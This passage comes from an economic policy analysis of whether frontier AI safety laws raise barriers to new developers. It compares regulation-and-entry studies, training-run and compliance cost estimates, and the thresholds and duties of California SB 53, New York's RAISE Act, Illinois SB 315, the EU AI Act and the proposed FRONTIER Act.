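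The study also leaves out several costs that matter for entry, including the one-time cost of learning the rules, outside lawyers, and profits lost through delay or uncertainty. It covers only existing companies, so it cannot count those that never started. Trebbi and colleagues cite Ryan's cement study as a case where such omissions are very important.

The share of American business establishments that were new fell from 13.7% in 1980 to 11.7% shortly before the 2008 recession. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, tested whether federal rules could explain this. They measured regulation with RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations and uses machine learning to estimate which industries each passage affects. They found no significant relationship between regulation and the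 decline, which occurred in heavily and lightly regulated industries alike.

Some rules may encourage new firms to enter a market. Health regulation, for instance, might make diners more willing to try a new restaurant. Similarly, an outside audit could make customers more willing to try an unknown AI developer, if they trusted the auditor.

Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse (2020), in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism*, argue that this result depends on how one measures entry. Goldschlag and Tabarrok's method assumes that a given increase in regulation lowers every industry's startup rate by the same number of percentage points. If the rate falls by two points, an industry that started at 4% loses half of its new businesses, while one that started at 10% loses a fifth. Chambers and his co-authors think it more natural to assume that regulation deters the same proportion of entrants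 in every industry. They cite a 2017 study by Bailey and Thomas, which made this assumption and found that 10% more regulation was associated with 0.5% fewer new firms. When Chambers and his co-authors let the effect on the startup rate vary between industries and over time, they found that more regulation was associated with the decline in the startup rate.

Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards (2022), in *Regulation, entrepreneurship, and firm size*, similarly found that 10% more restrictions were associated with 0.5% fewer firms of every size and, in small firms only, 0.6% lower employment. These are small correlations. If Bailey and Thomas's estimate held for larger changes, doubling regulation in an industry would reduce the number of new firms by about 3%, whereas entries into the cement industry fell by almost three quarters.

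Both estimates could be right. RegData counts a duty to file a form the same as a duty to obtain permission if both are written with the word "must". The average effect of thousands of such duties can be close to zero even if a few of them keep out almost all potential competitors.

Other economists blame regulation for more of the decline. Trebbi and colleagues cite research by Gutiérrez and Philippon that links regulation to falling entry and rising concentration in the United States. Lobbying is one possible reason large companies might bear lighter burdens. It also makes the statistics harder to interpret, because a powerful industry may obtain the rules it wants, in which case concentration would lead to regulation as well as result from it.

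### Why the results differ

The studies cover rules that differ in when a newcomer has to comply and whether it gets any relief.

| Law and industry | When did a newcomer have to comply? | Did newcomers or small firms get lighter duties? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act amendments, cement | Before opening a plant | No, new plants had extra duties | Entries fell from 15 to 4 |
| FDA rules, drugs | Before selling a drug | No general exemption from approval | Small companies' research suffered most |
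| GDPR, web technology | While operating | Mostly no | Concentration rose by 17%, then returned to normal |
| GDPR, apps | While operating | Mostly no | Entry fell by 47% |
| All regulation, US economy | Varies | Often | Highest compliance share in mid-sized firms; small or no effect on business formation |

In two of the industries in the table, companies needed approval before they could enter, and incumbents seem to have gained in both. This would be expected if delay does more damage than fees, but it is only two industries, and neither study separates the effects of waiting from those of the paperwork.

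Apps are an exception, since developers needed no approval under the GDPR and entry still fell by half. This is probably because many apps earn so little that even a modest legal bill can exceed the expected profit. Cement certification cost at most $10 million, and Ryan's estimates imply that a large plant costs about $350 million to build. Since the fee was less than 3% of the cost of a plant, the harm to competition probably came from something in addition to the fee. A company training a frontier model is much more like a cement producer than an app developer in this respect.

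Exemptions also made a large difference. They explain why the smallest American companies spend the least on compliance, although they can also discourage companies from growing, as the French labour rules did. The cement rules instead placed the heaviest duties on new plants, and an AI law with grandfathering would likewise place the heaviest duties on newcomers.

### How well does this evidence apply to AI?

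Most of the companies in these studies were small, and some of the laws covered millions of products. A law on frontier training might cover a handful of companies, each with hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to spend. These companies can hire lawyers, so AI challengers are probably less likely than app developers to give up because of the paperwork.

On the other hand, each challenger matters more when there are so few. In a market with six companies of equal size, losing one would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by 20%, which is more than the GDPR's peak effect on concentration in web technology. A national average that showed almost no effect on business formation would not be reassuring if the one affected company was the only serious challenger to OpenAI or Anthropic. AI challengers also depend on outside investors, and Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that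 venture investment in EU technology firms was lower after the GDPR.

Cement has the market structure most similar to AI's, with a few producers and very high entry costs. But Ryan's model of the cement industry assumes that demand does not grow, while demand for AI is growing quickly. He expects that growing demand would make companies compete harder to enter, although those that did enter might also build on a larger scale. A similar barrier might therefore deter fewer entrants in AI.

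The other difference is how long an incumbent's advantage lasts. A cement plant that opened before 1990 could keep operating for decades without going through the new certification. An AI company has to keep training new models to stay competitive, and if a rule applied to every new model, the company would have to comply each time. The cement result is therefore a better guide to the effects of a one-time licence than to those of a review of each model.

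Drug regulation is the closest match for a rule requiring approval of each AI model. The FDA also reviews each product before sale, and incumbents need a steady supply of new products. Thomas's results therefore deserve more weight here than the economy-wide averages, and they favour the ladder argument. But drug approval requires human trials that can take years, whereas a startup might easily survive an AI model review that took a few weeks.

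None of the studies isolates the effect of an audit rule. The closest comparison is the environmental reports that new cement plants had to commission from outside specialists. But those reports were part of a process that a plant had to complete before it could open, whereas an annual audit of a company already selling its models would not delay its launch.

The GDPR is the nearest comparison for disclosure rules, since it let companies start without permission. It probably harmed competition more than disclosure rules would, because it restricted how companies could earn money. It also gave websites a legal reason to prefer well-known vendors, since websites could be fined for sharing data improperly. Requiring AI developers to publish their safety plans would not give their customers a similar reason to prefer well-known developers, unless the law also made customers responsible for the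 models they chose.

No regulation in another industry is a good match for a training cap. The closest may be restrictions on cigarette and alcohol advertising. Studies that Johnson and colleagues cite found that these restrictions made those markets more concentrated. Advertising bans apply to everyone, but they can hurt a new brand more than an established one because the new brand still needs to make itself known. A cap on model size would likewise prevent a challenger from overtaking the leaders by training a larger model. But a cap would also hold back the leaders, and the comparison doesn't capture that effect.

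## How do compliance costs compare with the cost of training a base model?

Published estimates of compliance cost are small compared with the cost of training a model with 10^26 FLOP. The highest is about €1.4 million per model. Renting chips for the training run costs something like $140 million, and the related experiments usually cost several times more than that. However, the compliance estimates mostly count staff time and leave out the cost of delay, and nobody yet knows the market price of a thorough outside audit.

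### What a leading training run costs

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI. In *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, its researchers Cottier and Rahman (2024) found that the cost of the computing used to train the largest models was growing at that rate, or about 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of computation has grown even faster for frontier language models, at roughly five times a year since 2020. Costs rise more slowly because better chips do more computation per dollar.

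Costs seem to have grown more slowly since then. *The price of the frontier*, by the commentator Dror Poleg, charts Epoch's data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. That implies costs doubled about once a year. They would have risen about 32-fold if they had kept doubling every eight months after GPT-4 came out.

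Some of this slowdown may be due to missing data, since companies rarely publish how much computing they use. The largest training run Epoch knows of produced xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That model is more than a year old, and the leading companies have probably trained bigger ones since.

### The cost of a 10^26 FLOP run, step by step

Several laws use 10^26 FLOP as their threshold, so it is worth working out what a run of that size costs.

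1. Take a chip that can do at most 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose it averages 40% of its peak. It then does 4 × 10^14 operations a second.
2. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the chip does 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour.
3. Dividing 10^26 by 1.44 × 10^18 gives about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 50,000 chips would need 58 days.
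4. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million.

The result depends heavily on how close the developer's chips run to their peak speed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same formula for Chinese companies training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. It assumes that the chips run at 15% to 35% of peak speed during the main stage of training and that prices range from $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The table applies these assumptions to a 10^26 FLOP run and adds Nvidia's newer B200, which has a peak speed about 2.25 times the H100's. The B200's price of $4 an hour is an illustrative assumption.

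| Chip | Share of peak speed | Chip-hours (million) | Price per hour | Cost of run ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 40% | 69 | $2.00 | 139 |
| H800, favourable case | 35% | 80 | $1.50 | 120 |
| H800, unfavourable case | 15% | 187 | $3.00 | 562 |
| B200 | 40% | 31 | $4.00 | 123 |

A newer chip makes the run cheaper only if the gain in speed is proportionally larger than the increase in rent. Developers can also save money by training with less precise numbers. By Denain and Wu's figures, an H800 is about 1.5 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, which would cut the cost by about a third if the chips stayed equally busy.

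A startup may have to pay more per hour of computing than an incumbent. Anthropic usually books its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). When customers wanted more than it had booked, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a significantly higher price. A startup that can't book that far ahead would pay short-term prices for all its computing.

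A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take up much of a startup's funding, but OpenAI's data centers could finish it in about 41 hours if all their chips worked on it at 40% of peak speed. This is based on Epoch AI's estimate that the data centers hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. In practice the run would take longer, because OpenAI also has customers to serve and could not use all the chips together.

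### Experiments, failed runs and staff

Before the final training run of a model, a company runs experiments at smaller scales, generates synthetic data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of this went to the final runs for released models.

They found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, of which 22.6%, or about $32 million, went to final training runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, of which 12.3%, or about $27 million, went to final runs. Those runs covered all the models each company released in the period.

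If a new lab's spending followed the same pattern, a lab with a $140 million final run would spend between $620 million and $1.5 billion on research compute. This range is rough because it rests on three companies, and Denain and Wu put wide error bars on their estimate for each one.

Developers also pay research staff. A 2024 Epoch AI study found that these staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing the frontier models it examined. Hardware accounted for 47% to 67%, and energy for the rest.

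A company that is catching up might need fewer experiments because it can learn from the leaders which ideas work. It can read their papers, study how their models behave, or train on their outputs. MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs fits this theory, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. But Z.ai was also catching up, and its share was close to OpenAI's.

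### What incumbents spend

Anthropic, an incumbent developer, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to the filings for its stock market listing. At least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and internal use of Claude, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Hindustan Times reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, and had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

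Some of its competitors are even richer. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft together spent $230 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

### Estimates of compliance cost

There are few estimates of what it costs a developer to comply with a frontier AI law. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis of the state's law, estimates only what the state itself would spend. The Department of Justice expected to need $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants.

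According to the same document, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report before releasing each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The law's sponsors argued that these duties are minimal compared with what companies already do voluntarily. That argument is stronger for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had safety frameworks before the law, than for an entrant, which may have to write its first one.

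In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025), a critic of New York's RAISE Act, asked several AI chatbots to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with it. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $300 an hour, a rate meant to allow for some outside lawyers, the first year would cost between $320,000 and $840,000.

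Asking chatbots is a weak method, and Rinehart treats the wide range of answers as a sign of how unpredictable the law is. He was also reading an early version of the bill, which required regular outside audits, and his count of hours does not include an auditor's fee. The result is still informative because Rinehart opposes the bill and thinks its supporters underestimate the costs, yet his figures amount to roughly one full-time employee.

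Official estimates may well be too low. In earlier work for the think tank AEI, Rinehart compared official and chatbot estimates of the time businesses would need to comply with a different California rule, on risk assessments. The official estimate for the first year was 120 hours, while Claude's and Grok's estimates were 400 to 580. Even if Rinehart's RAISE Act figures were too low by the same factor of three to five, compliance would cost at most about $4 million in the first year.

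The most detailed study is The Future Society's three-part *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It examined the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, which were the strictest version then under negotiation.

- Internal evaluation would need five extra people for three months for a 10^24 FLOP model, and for 5.3 months for a 10^26 FLOP model. Their salaries would cost about €360,000 for the smaller model and €640,000 for the larger one.
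- External evaluation would cost about €100,000 for the smaller model and €410,000 for the larger one.
- Documentation and a quality management system would cost €360,000 for either.

These costs add up to about €820,000 for a 10^24 FLOP model and €1.4 million for a 10^26 FLOP model. A hundredfold increase in computation raises the compliance cost by only about 70%, so the cost is mostly fixed, which is a premise of the ladder argument.

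The Future Society concludes that compliance would cost 1.34% of the investment needed for a 10^24 FLOP model and 0.07% for a 10^26 FLOP model. It was campaigning for stricter rules, and its choice of denominator helps its case by making these percentages smaller. It divides by the cost of buying all the chips and employing a large staff for a year, which comes to almost €2 billion for the 10^26 FLOP model. Renting the chips for that model's final run would cost $140 million, and compliance would add a little over 1% to that. For the 10^24 FLOP model, renting the chips would cost only about $1.4 million, and compliance would add more than 50%.

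For most small labs, the right denominator is probably somewhere between these two. The cost of renting compute for one run excludes experiments and salaries, while The Future Society assumes that even the 10^24 FLOP model needs €41 million of labour, a figure based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022.

### What does an outside audit cost?

Outside audits are the least certain item in these estimates. The Future Society based its figures on expert consultation and comparable industries because nonprofits and universities were doing most evaluations of AI models, and their costs did not reflect market prices. It assumed that auditing would become routine, like a product inspection. An auditor who worked inside a company for months would cost far more than €410,000.

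Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is the largest example so far. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Critics have misdescribed this as a $1 billion payment from Anthropic to Accenture. The evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. The figure is planned investment rather than the price of an audit, and no law required the arrangement.

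Some of that investment might help other developers. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* reports that the two companies plan to work with other evaluators and AI developers in similar ways. If Accenture trains several hundred people to examine frontier models, a startup could later hire some of them.

Developers do not always pay their evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit, had also begun to receive employee-like access. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly for now, but thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. With such funding, an entrant would have to give its evaluators access and staff time but would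 not have to pay them.

### Three companies compared

The table compares three levels of compliance cost with the annual research compute budgets of three companies. The lowest, $1.5 million, is close to the highest published estimate. The middle one, $10 million, is an invented figure that allows for an expensive audit. The highest, $200 million, is what Anthropic would spend each year if it spread $1 billion evenly over five years.

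The figure for Anthropic's budget is double its research spending in the first half of 2026, so it understates the current level. It also includes some internal use. The new lab is a hypothetical one that trains a single 10^26 FLOP model and, like MiniMax, needs relatively few experiments. The small lab is MiniMax. At the prices used above, the $32 million it spent on final runs would buy less than a quarter of 10^26 FLOP, even if all of it had gone on one model.

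| Company | Research compute per year | $1.5 million | $10 million | $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $11.9 billion | 0.01% | 0.08% | 1.7% |
| Well-funded new lab | $620 million | 0.2% | 1.6% | 32% |
| MiniMax, if a law covered it | $141 million | 1.1% | 7% | 142% |

In every column, the burden on the new lab is about 19 times as heavy as on Anthropic, and the burden on MiniMax is about 84 times as heavy. Sacks is right that big labs can absorb these fixed costs more easily. But at the published estimates, the cost to a new lab would still be very small, and a 10^26 FLOP threshold would exempt a company of MiniMax's size altogether. Compliance would have to cost about $31 million a year, some 20 times the highest published estimate, to take 5% of the new lab's research compute budget.

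Only the last column supports the strong version of the ladder argument. A law that required every frontier developer to match Anthropic's spending on evaluation would take a third of the new lab's budget, and few investors would tolerate that. How a bill defines "independent audit" therefore matters. Checking whether a company followed its own safety plan might cost about as much as the first or second column shows, while a permanent team of outside experts could cost far more.

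As with the invented startup earlier, delay could matter more than any of these fees. The new lab spends about $1.7 million a day on research compute, so losing one day would cost it more than the published estimates of compliance costs for a whole model. The Future Society's study includes salaries for 5.3 months of internal evaluation, but not the cost of waiting for the result. Stopping work for that long would waste about $275 million of compute, nearly 200 times the estimated cost of compliance, though in practice the lab could do much of the testing during training and use its chips for the next model while it waited.

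### Has the cost of capital already removed the ladder?

Supporters of regulation sometimes reply that laws can't shut startups out because the price of computing already does. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center requires $38 billion upfront. No safety law costs developers anything close to that.

The counterargument is that the cost of entry depends on what an entrant is trying to do. Matching the leaders' newest models gets more expensive every year, but matching what they could do two years ago gets cheaper as chips improve and methods spread. On this view, entry would become feasible again without legal restrictions, and a fixed compliance cost would make up a larger share of the total as other costs fell.

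Evidence from recent entrants gives both sides some support. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, published in December 2024, said the final training run used 2.79 million H800 GPU hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The company said this excluded earlier research and experiments. If the final run took the same share of research compute as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek's total research compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million.

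Other companies have trained large base models on a similar scale. The computation figures in the table come from the rule of six operations per parameter per token. These models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the calculation counts only those.

| Developer and model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training computation (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
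| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Arcee's Trinity Large (2026) | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1% |

Arcee, a small American company, said that it spent about $20 million, including salaries, on Trinity Large and three smaller models. This suggests that small companies can train base models too. A $1.5 million compliance bill would have taken over 7% of Arcee's budget, and a $10 million audit would have taken half. A law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have cost Arcee nothing, since it could have used 75 times as much computation before reaching the threshold.

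Other entrants have raised far more. Reflection AI, an American lab that plans to publish its models' weights, raised $2 billion, according to an ARPU headline. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025, and the French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion that September. Each sum would cover the research compute for a 10^26 FLOP model, though perhaps with little left over if the cost is at the upper end of the range. The highest published compliance estimate is less than 0.1% of each sum.

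So the need for capital has not shut out developers who want to train a good base model. It is harder to say whether it has shut out those who want to overtake OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of China's six leading AI companies train strong models cheaply, but Epoch AI found that the six together earn only about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. Competing with those two also depends on having customers, the computing capacity to serve them, and access to American markets.

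Anthropic's history suggests that it is possible to close the gap. Its compute budget for 2023 was less than a quarter of what Reflection AI raised. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, and Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing connected with the project. Investors will evidently lend a great deal to a challenger before it has the revenue to match, though Anthropic was well established by then.

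The reply about falling costs is strongest when the threshold is fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of computation falls by 30% a year. In five years a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $24 million instead of $140 million, and a company like Arcee might be able to afford one. A compliance cost of $1.5 million would then be 6% of the price of the run, and a $10 million audit would be over 40%. The leading models would probably have used far more than 10^26 FLOP by then, so the law would add the largest percentage to the costs of the companies furthest behind.

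From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. Its recommendations do not change the threshold by themselves, so a small lab's protection would still depend on legislators changing the threshold before computation became cheap enough for the lab to reach it.

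## Which developers do current laws and bills cover?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but none covers developers that train with less than 10^26 FLOP. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a challenger that has raised billions but has no revenue avoids most of them. The European Union's AI Act covers more newcomers because its strictest duties begin at 10^25 FLOP and it has no revenue test. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would sort developers into three tiers and be stricter with small frontier developers than the state laws are.

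| Law | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Test for the heavier duties | Main duties | Highest fine | Start | Relief for small companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | All: basic report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days. Large: safety framework, risk summaries | $1 million per violation, large developers only | 1 January 2026 | No framework, no fines |
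| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as California | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also register and pay a share of costs | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, large developers only | 1 January 2027 | As California; university research exempt |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as California | As New York. Large: also a yearly outside audit | As New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | As California; 90 days to hire a first auditor |
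| EU AI Act | About 10^23 for basic duties, 10^25 for strict ones | None | Basic: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data. Strict: risk evaluation and reduction, incident reports, security | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Simpler compliance; less documentation for open-source models below 10^25 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months, in two steps | Model and incident reports, then framework and audit, then continuous outside assessment | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not law | Fewer duties in lower tiers; 90 days after moving up |

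### Three states, nearly the same law

All three state laws set the threshold for a frontier developer at 10^26 FLOP. The total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, which matters for companies that modify other developers' models. A frontier developer counts as "large" if its revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year. That figure includes the revenue of any company that controls it or that it controls.

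California's law came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). A small frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires only information that most companies would put on a product page anyway: a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use.

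The same developer must report critical safety incidents to the state and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Stolen model weights count as a critical incident only if someone is hurt or killed as a result, so few small developers will ever have such an incident to report.

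Legislators made the law lighter for small developers. An analysis for the California Legislature describes amendments that required a safety framework only from large developers and a less demanding report from those below $500 million. Legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly. The penalty clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that failed to publish its report would break the law, but the state could not fine it under that clause.

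New York started with a different test. The RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million in total on computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul thought the bill was not specific enough and had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed them on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

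Replacing the spending test with a revenue test greatly helped well-funded newcomers. A single 10^26 FLOP training run costs about $140 million in rented chips, so under the spending test almost any developer that trained a frontier model would have immediately counted as large. Under the revenue test, a developer can spend billions on training and not count as large until it earns enough revenue.

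New York also requires large developers to register. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the law gives officials no safety test for refusing it. The law makes the shares "pro rata" without specifying in proportion to what. A company with $501 million in revenue would pay as much as Google if the regulator divided its costs equally, but only a trivial fee if it divided them by revenue.

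Illinois added an audit requirement with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Reporting and registration begin in January 2027, but large developers have until January 2028 to publish a framework and begin annual audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a company that becomes a large developer after January 2028 has 90 days to hire an auditor. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's transparency section, including whether it has followed its own framework, but does not have to decide whether its models are safe enough.

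Because these laws are similar, complying with all of them costs less. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them a de facto national standard. A developer that writes one framework and reports every incident within 72 hours would meet most of the requirements of all three. Other states may copy their thresholds. Utah's HB 286 used the same ones, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

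### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they trained it. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements.

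The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the open-source exemption does not apply to such a model. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite reaching the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

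Established companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market on 2 August 2025 into compliance, while newer models must comply from their release. This temporary exemption is probably a small advantage, because a model from early 2025 has little commercial value by 2027. An exemption that lasted for decades, as one covering the life of a cement plant would, would matter far more.

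EU fines grow with revenue for large companies but not for small ones. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion. One with no revenue could still be fined up to €15 million, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate. In the states, the larger company could be fined at most $1 million for a first violation, or 0.0025% of its annual revenue.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

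Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill sorts companies into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, and a company must meet both thresholds to move up a tier. The table follows the July text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Tier | Test | What the tier adds | Time for a newly covered company |
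|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | A report with each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration and a fee; regular summaries of risks from internal use | 90 days |
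| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | A licensed outside body that continuously assesses whether the safeguards are adequate | 90 days |

Developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below it. Large developers would have at least a year to comply after the bill became law. Very large developers would have at least a year after the government licensed the first verifier able to take on a client, because few such bodies exist.

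This bill would license verifiers. Developers would not need a licence to train or release a model, and a verifier could not block a release. The verifier would report any weaknesses at least every six months and recommend corrections. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. That power would cover frontier developers in every tier, so a small company could face a suspension even though it was not required to undergo audits.

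The spending tests limit how large the fixed costs can be relative to a covered company's AI spending. A company in the large tier has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, an average of at least $333 million a year. The hypothetical $10 million audit from the previous section would be at most 3% of that annual average, and the highest published estimate of compliance costs, about $1.5 million, would be less than half a percent. In the very large tier, average spending is at least $3.3 billion a year, so an evaluation program costing $200 million a year, on the scale of Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, would take at most about 6%. The bill might affect competition in other ways, but it would not subject a company with MiniMax's budget to a cost that only the richest companies can pay.

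The state penalty clauses exempt the lowest tier, small frontier developers, but the FRONTIER Act's clause applies to all frontier developers, with fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. The bill also defines a critical incident more broadly, counting any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. A startup with a frontier model and a weak security team would face more legal risk under this bill than under California's law.

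The bill's prospects are uncertain. Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July version would have stopped states from enforcing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Under the outline, the bill would instead set minimum standards and leave more protective state laws in force. If Illinois kept its own audit requirement, a developer might have to satisfy two slightly different audit laws, though one auditor could probably cover both.

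Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The state laws also face some risk, because a December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

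### Three invented companies

Suppose that three companies want to sell models in both the United States and Europe.

- The startup has trained a model with 10^24 FLOP and has $2 million in annual revenue.
- The laboratory has raised $3 billion, spent $1.5 billion of it on AI development in the past two years, and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It has no revenue.
- The incumbent has trained several models above 10^26 FLOP, has $40 billion in annual revenue and spends tens of billions on AI.

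| Law | Startup | Laboratory | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nothing | Basic model report and incident reports, without fines | All duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing | Same as California | All duties, including registration |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nothing | Same as California | All duties, including the audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary | All duties, including risk evaluation | All duties |
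| FRONTIER Act | Nothing | Lowest tier, with fines | All three tiers |

The startup has no obligations in the United States, where it could train a model with 100 times as much compute before any of the thresholds applied. In Europe it has paperwork to do, but less than the cost estimates in the previous section suggest. The Future Society based its €820,000 estimate for a 10^24 FLOP model on a draft of the Act, and more than half of that was for internal and external evaluation. The final Act requires risk evaluations only for models with systemic risk.

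The laboratory can afford a safety team, but almost none of the state requirements apply to it. It does not have to file even the basic report until it releases its model to outsiders. It would not have to produce a safety framework, an audit or summaries of internal risks, even if its model were as capable as the incumbent's. For now, these laws give it an advantage over the incumbent, contrary to the ladder argument.

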